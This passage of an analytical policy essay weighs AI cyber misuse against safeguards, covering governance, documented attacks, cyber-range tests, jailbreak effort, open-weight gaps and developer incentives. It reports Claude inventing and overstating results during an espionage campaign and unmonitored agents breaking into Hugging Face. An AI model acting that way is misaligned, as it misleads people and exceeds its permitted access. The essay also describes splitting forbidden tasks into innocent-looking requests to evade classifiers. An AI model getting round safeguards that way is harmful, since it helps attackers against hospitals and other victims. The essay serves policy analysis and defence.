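An earlier OpenAI blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concentrated on developers. It proposed a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models, and a national framework based on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. It also finds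 the blueprint vague on liability for severe harms, which would create consequences for breaching the other duties.

### Britain's voluntary system

The United Kingdom has a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no statute on frontier AI safety. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will get access to a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

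The committee identifies ten gaps in British law, including no power to halt a release and no duty to report incidents. It proposes, among other remedies, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and a criminal offence of misusing models for harm. The duty would change more than the offence, which would probably add little against intruders because unauthorised access and extortion are already crimes in Britain.

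*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports pledges that the minister made in October. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain plans to pursue such an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a dedicated British bill. Until such a bill passes, the institute depends on the companies' consent.

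### Capture, delay and developers out of reach

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. This is a risk with AI because companies know more about their models than any official does and are helping to draft the laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

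The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to distrust a bill that a company has written, but not a reason to let the company write all its own rules. Legislators can reduce the risk by not letting developers choose and pay their own auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Revenue thresholds help with another form of capture, in which large companies welcome rules that small rivals can't afford to follow.

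Delay is a harder objection to answer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports independent verifiers, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep pace with AI. A legislature can partly avoid this problem by writing the duty into law and letting a regulator update the tests and thresholds. Emergency powers also help, and the SAFE AI Act would give them to the Commerce Secretary almost at once. These powers give officials more discretion, which was the complaint about Lutnick's letter, so their use should require published reasons and be open to a quick appeal.

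Finally, rules may constrain only the companies that comply with them. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute asked Thomas and colleagues how the US government would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. The British committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of UK law. *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes the technology expert Samm Sacks as saying that cyber vulnerabilities "don’t map neatly onto state borders".

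National rules can still reach foreign models in some ways. The EU's duties apply to any developer that offers a model there, and a government can regulate the local hosts that run a foreign model and the businesses that build products on it. None of this stops a criminal who has already downloaded an open-weight model. The committee therefore wants stronger safeguards before an irreversible release, the last point at which a regulator could intervene. For a model published in China, only a Chinese regulator could do so.

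## How much language models add to what attackers can do

Whether strict safeguards are worth the burden they place on defenders depends on how much models add to what attackers can do. Refusing to help an intruder break into a hospital may save the hospital $10 million if he could not have done it without a model, but it protects nobody if he could have broken in just as easily on his own.

### The public record of misuse

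Most of what outsiders know about misuse comes from companies that sell AI models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole organisations' data and demanded money not to release it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes spying by a group that the company says is Chinese state-sponsored. According to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), Google reported in November 2026 what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish.

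| | Extortion, 2025 | Spying, 2025 | Automated attacks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | One criminal | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Russian-speaking hackers, whom Google did not name |
| Models | Claude | Claude | Several commercial and locally run models |
| Targets | At least 17 organisations "potentially" affected | About 30 organisations | French media, entertainment and education websites; no total given |
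| Breaches | No separate count | "A handful" | Some, but no count |
| Model's share of the work | No figure | 80–90% of tactical work | All of it, once the system was running |
| How it came to light | Not disclosed | Sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection | Google found a server that the attackers had left exposed |

In the extortion case, the criminal used Claude to help decide which data to steal and to study victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic concludes that one person with an agent can now have the impact of a criminal team. The attacks hit seventeen organisations in about a month, which makes that plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say how many the criminal had attacked before using Claude. It is also unclear whether the criminal was a beginner, since they gave the agent a file of preferred methods.

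The same report contains better evidence that models help beginners. It describes people with few technical skills using AI to develop ransomware, which Anthropic thinks would once have taken years of training. But criminals without that training could already rent ransomware, so being able to write it doesn't necessarily mean more victims.

Anthropic noticed the spying campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on it. Anthropic based its 80–90% estimate on the pace and pattern of activity, which peaked at several requests a second. The group got into only a few of its targets, but these included major technology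 companies and government agencies.

The system Google found needed no such approvals. It attacked websites through flaws that software makers had just fixed, before the sites' owners had installed the fixes. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the server also held data stolen from victims, so at least some of the attacks had worked. The attacks were still misuse, because people built the system and set it running.

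Other evidence suggests that attackers' use of AI is spreading. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* covers a later case in which attackers used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. On 13 November the FBI warned that since at least August attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available agent system for authorised security tests, against banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies.

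### Tests on simulated networks

A cyber range is an imitation of a real network where people or models can practise attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges to measure how much of an intrusion a model can carry out alone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

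AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

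GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's result is good evidence of reliability on this network, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20.

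The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At $168 a run, the low end of the typical demands in the extortion case would pay for more than 400 runs.

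Some differences between Zero Energy and a real attack made the task easier, and others made it harder. The differences below come from Zorz's account, and the right-hand column gives their likely effects.

| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than for a member of the public |
| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts | Easier |
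| An error in a router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines | Easier |
| Some Windows security features were off | Easier |
| The software lacked fixes from September 2026 onwards | Easier than a fully updated network, but many real networks are further behind |
| The network had no real users and no neglected old systems | Harder, because both often give attackers a way in |
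| No human guided the models | Harder |
| The network used no cloud services, unlike most organisations | Unclear |

The most important omission is probably active defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated network attacks (100% against 94%) and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (100% against 85%), but barely higher on evading detection (52% against 51%). A model that has become much better at breaking in but barely better at hiding would do especially well on a range with no active defenders. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's result, because Zero Energy had some of its protections turned off and gave the models a head start.

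NCSC still treated the result as a warning. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that the models' progress changes the risk for every organisation, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice is sensible even if no criminal can yet repeat the test, because the hospital would need months to improve its defences, and only a few months earlier OpenAI's best model could not get through Zero Energy at all.

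### From ability to added harm

AISI measured what models can do under set conditions, while Anthropic and Google documented what attackers did with them. The case for strict safeguards depends on added harm, which is the harm that happens with models minus the harm that would have happened without them. A model can have great ability that no criminal uses, and even heavy criminal use adds little harm if criminals would otherwise have done the same work by hand.

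Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work in the spying campaign doesn't establish how much harm Claude added. Suppose each target took 100 hours of work, of which the group's staff did 10 to 20. Attacking 30 targets would then have taken the staff 300 to 600 hours. If that was all the time they had, they could have attacked only three to six targets without Claude, so Claude added at least 24. But if the group had enough skilled staff with time to spare, it could have attacked all 30 anyway, and Claude added none.

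A randomised trial could measure part of the difference. Researchers would recruit people of different skill levels, assign them at random to different tools, and have them attack the same closed network while a security team defended it. The success rates below are invented.

| Tools available to the attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking tools and web search | 5% |
| Those tools and an open-weight model | 15% |
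| All of the above and a commercial model with its safeguards on | 17% |
| All of the above and the same commercial model with its safeguards off | 40% |

In this example, AI raises the success rate by 35 percentage points, and the commercial safeguards prevent 23 points of that increase. But if attackers using the unguarded commercial model had succeeded only 18% of the time, the safeguards would prevent just one point, even though AI had more than tripled the success rate. Models can therefore add a great deal to attacks while one company's refusals prevent very little. The sceptics need only the second claim to show that strict refusals are not worth their drawbacks.

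To estimate harm from success rates, researchers would also have to estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries and how much a successful attack costs the victim, then subtract the attacks that defenders prevented with the same models. This is difficult, partly because volunteers differ from criminals and partly because a better model may come out before the trial ends. Zorz notes that AISI's test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though AISI said that a person steering the agent could improve the results.

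### Old weaknesses and faster attackers

Sceptics have good evidence that attackers mostly use familiar tools on familiar weaknesses. Anthropic found that the spying group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools. A year later, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it saw attackers' agents exploit were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

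Still, NCSC found that AI agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run in large numbers. They can find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without much changing their goals. Harm depends on the number of attacks as well as their novelty, and many hospitals have old weaknesses that nobody has yet looked for, so I would not give the sceptics' point much weight as evidence that models are harmless.

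NCSC's account gives less support to strict refusals on commercial services, because NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available agent systems, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

Unreliable output also limits what attackers gain. During the spying campaign, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Google saw a similar problem in October 2026, when hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Most didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them.

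Mistakes matter less when an attacker can test the results easily. If one exploit in a hundred works and a program tries them all, the 99 failures do the attacker little harm, though they may alert the victim. Defenders also lose time working out which exploits are real. The newest models are more reliable, at least on tasks with a clear finish. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, whereas Mythos Preview had failed 7 times out of 10 on a much easier range in the spring. Deciding which of a company's stolen documents are valuable has no clear finish, so invented results may remain a problem for longer in that work.

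The companies' own accounts also warrant caution. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and it chooses which cases to publish. A dramatic case makes its model look powerful and its staff look vigilant. Outsiders had little to check such accounts against in 2025, but they now have more. Google's evidence came from the attackers' own server, and the NCSC and the FBI, neither of which sells models, have both warned of attacks on many kinds of organisation. These sources make it hard to doubt that attackers are using agents, but none of them shows what the same attackers would have done without AI.

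Trends in the number of attacks might help show how much language models add to what attackers can do, but so far they are hard to interpret. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were releasing fixes at record rates in September, with no comparable rise in attacks. Experts had still not seen such a rise in early November. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Some of that rise may come from attackers using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand. For example, if attackers carry out 100 attacks a month by hand and then start using AI for 40 of them, the number of attacks with AI rises from zero to 40 while the total stays the same.

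Google's count of zero-days is more suggestive. Attackers exploited 22 in August 2026, compared with about 11 a month earlier in the year and 8 a month in 2025. That looks like a real increase in a serious kind of attack, but the August figure covers only one month, and the count doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers used a model to find.

The evidence therefore supports strict refusals much more strongly for breaking into a well-defended network autonomously than for help with known flaws. Only the newest models have managed such a break-in in AISI's tests. Refusing to carry out these attacks could prevent a lot of harm until models without safeguards can do the same.

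### What defenders gain

In June 2026 the Five Eyes alliance warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The change came quickly for software maintainers. By November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

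Publishing a fix also reveals to attackers that older versions have a flaw. Suppose an automated system like the one Google found needs a day to turn a fix into an attack. A bank that installs updates within hours is protected before the attack exists. A hospital that installs them once a month could be exposed for up to four weeks. If AI helps software makers find more flaws, the bank becomes safer, but the hospital has more updates to install and intruders have more ways in until it installs them.

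Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. A hospital shows why this might be true. An intruder whose agent crashes a server loses nothing and can try another. A hospital technician can't let her own agent take the appointment system offline without asking the people who use it, and she would be blamed if it deleted patients' records. Chismon also thinks autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

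Today's attacking agents are easy to spot, which gives defenders one advantage. Google describes them as trading stealth for speed, and NCSC calls their activity noisy. This advantage may not last, because Google expects later versions to hide better, and NCSC warns that they might if their makers prioritise stealth. NCSC also says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. That is encouraging for organisations with staff to install updates and read alerts, but a small hospital without such staff will probably benefit less from the same models than its attackers will.

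## Whether safeguards withstand determined attackers and freely available models

Strict refusals can keep an intruder from using a model to break into a well-defended network only if the safeguards on the best commercial models withstand determined attackers, and if no model without safeguards is good enough to do the same job. Test results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that neither condition will hold for long.

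### What outside testers found

By December 2025, AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, but finding them was taking much longer. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. AISI found this improvement only for certain kinds of malicious request, so it may not apply to hacking. Protection also varies between companies, so an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

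Government testers often get help that an attacker wouldn't. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and the private reasoning of its safety monitors. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores. A jailbreak that takes AISI several hours might therefore take a criminal much longer. But criminals have no deadline, and one who succeeds can share the technique. Anthropic also found that repeated testing uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would, so a short test that finds no weaknesses is only weak evidence that the safeguards are secure.

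The most detailed outside results on cyber safeguards concern Anthropic's Fable models. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, and their report led to the export controls of June 2026. Three security firms, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, later tested Fable 5.1.

| Tester and model | Effort | What the tester obtained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Fable 5 | Anthropic gives no figure | Several vulnerabilities and one demonstration exploit | Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |
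| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but four with a weaker model's help | No single flaw to repair, since Anthropic's policy allows the kinds of request involved |
| 10a Labs, Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts, some automated | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon | Nothing to repair |
| Gray Swan, Fable 5.1 | An automated attacker, with 24 coding scenarios and 200 requests for information | No working exploits, and useful information on 2 of the 200 requests | Anthropic reports no specific repair |

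These results are good evidence that Fable 5.1 resists a few days of skilled effort, but weaker evidence that it would resist a state. Seventy-four hours is about two weeks' work for one person, and an intelligence agency that assigned 50 people for a month could spend roughly 8,000 hours, more than 100 times as much. Anthropic also published the results itself.

CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Yet the government considered a weakness in the first version serious enough to justify restricting the model. These judgements are compatible, because a very strong safeguard can still have a gap. Anthropic objected in June that applying the government's standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".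 If the standard required safeguards that nobody could get past, Anthropic was probably right.

### Why an imperfect barrier still helps

Making a jailbreak slower does little to stop a criminal who expects a large ransom. If his time is worth $50 an hour, a ten-minute jailbreak costs him about $8, and one that takes 40 times as long costs about $330. Neither amount would deter someone hoping for $75,000, the low end of the usual demands in the 2025 extortion case. The extra hours might discourage a bored teenager or someone with a minor grudge.

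Delaying attackers matters more because developers keep closing the jailbreaks they discover. Suppose a developer closes each jailbreak 14 days after an attacker starts using it, and the attacker only then begins looking for another. If each search takes one day, the attacker has a working jailbreak 93% of the time. If each search takes 40 days, the attacker has one only 26% of the time and may lose the model's help during an intrusion.

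A long search also gives the developer more chances to notice the attacker. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests. If each request had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting an attacker's account banned, he would have about a 0.15% chance of sending that many from a single account. He could open new accounts, but reviewers might connect them with the old one. Innocent-looking requests would carry a lower risk, which is one reason attackers might disguise their work.

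### Tasks split into innocent-looking parts

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures of Fable 5.1's safeguards. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers had divided a forbidden task into requests that were each defensive or educational. They never told the model the target or the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Four of the ten attempts produced a working exploit, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

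Checking requests one at a time can't reliably stop an attacker who splits an attack into separate steps, because the harm comes from combining them. Suppose one step is a request to repair a known flaw, and 10,000 honest users ask for the same kind of repair for every attacker who does. A classifier that blocked the attacker at that step would also have to block the honest users, including, for example, a hospital technician.

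Monitoring whole conversations and account histories, as OpenAI does, catches more misuse than checking each request separately. But an attacker may spread the work across several companies' services, and then no single developer sees enough of it to recognise the plan. Developers could share records of suspicious accounts, though this would expose some honest customers' work to other companies.

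Splitting up a task also takes skill. The attacker has to know what parts an exploit needs and how they fit together, and a beginner usually wants the model because he lacks this knowledge. Anthropic says that every successful approach took a lot of manual work and suited only one task. Safeguards therefore probably hold up much better against novices than against experts.

Anthropic expects that weaker models would have produced similar exploits without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the four successes gave the testers little they couldn't have had anyway. Having the same testers repeat the tasks with only the weaker model would test this, but Anthropic gives no results from such a comparison.

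### How far open-weight models trail

Few attackers will try to get past Fable's safeguards if a model without safeguards works equally well. Classifiers, account monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model gets none of them. The download does include the effects of refusal training, which are part of the model's parameters, but anyone who has the parameters can often undo them easily. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded.

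AISI's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience. It also ran the models on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between release dates.

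| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from only a few simulations. CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which supports the four-month figure. The gap depends on which abilities are tested. When CAISI (2026) combined cyber tests with tests of other abilities, it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind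 the best models.

AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the most recent advances as quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and neither open-weight model in its comparison had matched them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3, as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the program under attack, while the strongest models did so for about 20.

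Averages may understate the danger, because an attacker can try again. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that a run of the length it used cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Last Ones doesn't include defenders, though, and on a real network each failed attempt might alert them.

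### Chinese and American models compared

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the Chinese model 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks with no openly malicious purpose, and it refused none. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking simulated networks either. American models' defaults are much stricter here. Astra, for example, almost never writes a proof-of-concept exploit for the general public. Security professionals whose requests American models refuse would see GLM-5.2's behaviour as an advantage.

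CAISI tested the American models as the public receives them, with the developers' classifiers switched on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any such classifiers, and it cautions that Z.ai's own service might behave differently. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from comparing a closed service with an open-weight model, so the results don't show that Chinese developers care less about misuse. The difference in test conditions matters less for predicting misuse, because attackers can also run GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

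GLM-5.2 resisted publicly known jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but this helps mainly when a company hosts the model for customers. People who host it themselves can remove its refusal behaviour, according to CAISI, whose tests therefore show only how much help an attacker could get by prompting alone.

### What defenders can do with the delay

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. The developer of a closed model that can find flaws no earlier model could gives vetted defenders full access and blocks everyone else. Defenders find the flaws, software makers write fixes, and organisations install them. When an open-weight model reaches the same level, fewer systems will be vulnerable to attack, so the safeguards will have been useful even if they fail completely a year later.

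The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Chinese models have improved since early 2025 but stayed behind American ones throughout, so there has always been some delay to take advantage of. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so if the gap remains at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match it between January and April 2027.

How much this helps depends on how quickly organisations install fixes, and there seem to be no good public figures on that. Suppose that each month a tenth of the machines still exposed to a flaw receive the fix. The table shows how many would be safe by the time an open-weight model caught up, both if the fix were ready immediately and if finding the flaw and writing the fix took two months.

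| Gap | Protected, if the fix is ready at once | Protected, if the fix takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 65% | 57% |
| 7 months | 52% | 41% |
| 4 months | 34% | 19% |

In this example, shortening the gap from ten months to four cuts the share of protected machines by about half if the fix is ready at once, and by two thirds if it takes two months to be ready. Installing the fix faster can make up for much of the loss. If the fix were ready at the start and a third of the machines still exposed received it each month, about 80% would be safe after four months.

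The argument fails if attackers get the restricted ability before the delay ends. They could steal the model's parameters, take over an approved user's account or find a lasting jailbreak. It also fails if the defenders who need the model can't use it because default safeguards block their requests or no vetting scheme has admitted them. For example, a hospital gains little from a four-month head start if its software supplier spends those months waiting for access.

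Some systems will never receive a fix, perhaps because the manufacturer has closed or because a hospital can't take a machine out of service. Delaying attackers only postpones the attack on these systems. The hospital could use the time to disconnect the machine from the rest of its network, but only if someone knows the machine is at risk.

Attackers learn about flaws from published fixes, so they may need only a modest open-weight model to exploit a flaw that only a restricted model could find. Organisations that are slow to install updates could therefore be exposed well before open-weight models match restricted ones.

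Finally, each new closed model may uncover flaws that its predecessors missed, so defenders have to repeat the process. They will make lasting progress only if they also create fewer flaws, for instance by having a strong model check software before release. This strategy is much harder to apply to hospital equipment than to browsers that update themselves, which are probably the best case because a fix can reach most users within days.

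### The case for open weights

Supporters of open-weight models can argue that defenders need tools that no outside company can take away. In June, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight because of a government order unrelated to their conduct. A hospital that had downloaded GLM-5.2 would have kept it. AISI lists this dependability as a benefit of open weights, along with low running costs and the freedom to adapt a model to a particular task.

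Privacy is another advantage of open-weight models. A hospital technician investigating a break-in may have logs containing patients' details that she isn't allowed to send to an AI company, but she can analyze them with a model running on the hospital's own machines. She also avoids the false positives that stopped Hugging Face from using commercial models on its attack logs.

Open weights also make independent scrutiny easier. CAISI could download GLM-5.2, run it on its own servers and check its results against the developer's published scores. CAISI and AISI examined Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights, but Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to a selection of tests. University researchers depend even more on open weights because they have less influence over developers than governments do. AISI also needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

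These are strong reasons to want good open-weight models, but they don't remove the main objection, which is that nobody can withdraw a copy after release, whether the hospital or the intruder has it. AISI says no current method guarantees safety, though combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access could reduce the risk.

The objection is weaker when equally capable models are already available. Once attackers have Kimi K3, withholding another model of the same ability would deprive defenders of a choice and protect almost nobody. The most important decision is whether to publish the first open-weight model at a new level of hacking ability. Its developer could first offer it as an online service, giving defenders several months to use it before publishing the parameters. Moonshot planned an 11-day gap for Kimi K3, which is too short for most organisations to fix many vulnerabilities.

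## How commercial and competitive incentives affect safeguards

A developer that delays releasing a model for several months gives hospitals time to install security fixes, but it loses sales while it waits. Because most of the benefit of such safeguards goes to outsiders, supporters of liability and regulation expect developers to spend too little on them. Developers reply that they have good business reasons to keep their safeguards strong.

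### What strong safeguards cost a developer

When models refuse requests, some customers turn to other models. Hugging Face finished an investigation with a Chinese model after commercial ones refused to help, and some security vendors now keep an alternative ready. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that customers also complained about how often Anthropic's first Fable and Mythos models refused. In September, while preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic released later versions that it said would interrupt some users for cybersecurity reasons roughly 60% less often per session.

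A more accurate classifier would also interrupt people less, so the drop doesn't prove that Anthropic weakened its safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests, the new classifiers still flagged almost every prohibited request. But some of the drop probably came from a policy change, since Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for flaws and Fable 5 did not.

False positives are more disruptive when a customer runs agents for hours at a time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when Astra's checks flag an action in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review it. If a deployer's software is calling the model directly, the task stops. An agent that a company left working overnight could stop after ten minutes, and the company might not notice until morning.

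Monitoring uses computing power that a developer could otherwise sell or use for research. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. Inference is the computing a model does when it produces output, as opposed to the computing that adjusts its parameters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls the overhead "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it when monitored inference is only part of the computing. For example, if a training run costs $100 million in computing, of which $60 million goes on having the model attempt tasks, monitoring all those attempts would add $12 million, or 12% of the cost of the run.

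OpenAI required this monitoring for everything Astra does with tools, and for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. The monitors look for agents that break into systems, steal data or defeat safeguards, so the expense goes mainly toward preventing autonomous misbehaviour. OpenAI's August statement gives no comparable figure for screening the public's requests for misuse. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had left the agents that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company did not cite expense as the reason.

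Delay may be the largest burden that safeguards place on developers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

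Losing customers does the most harm to a developer with large fixed bills. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion in hand and is profitable, so it could pay for many classifiers. The pressure on safeguards comes more from the fear of falling behind a rival than from the cost of any one safeguard.

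Some signs suggest that this fear affects safety work. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). I would not put much weight on a disputed report about how OpenAI organises its teams, and the additional safeguards on Astra are evidence against such an effect.

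### Why developers pay for them anyway

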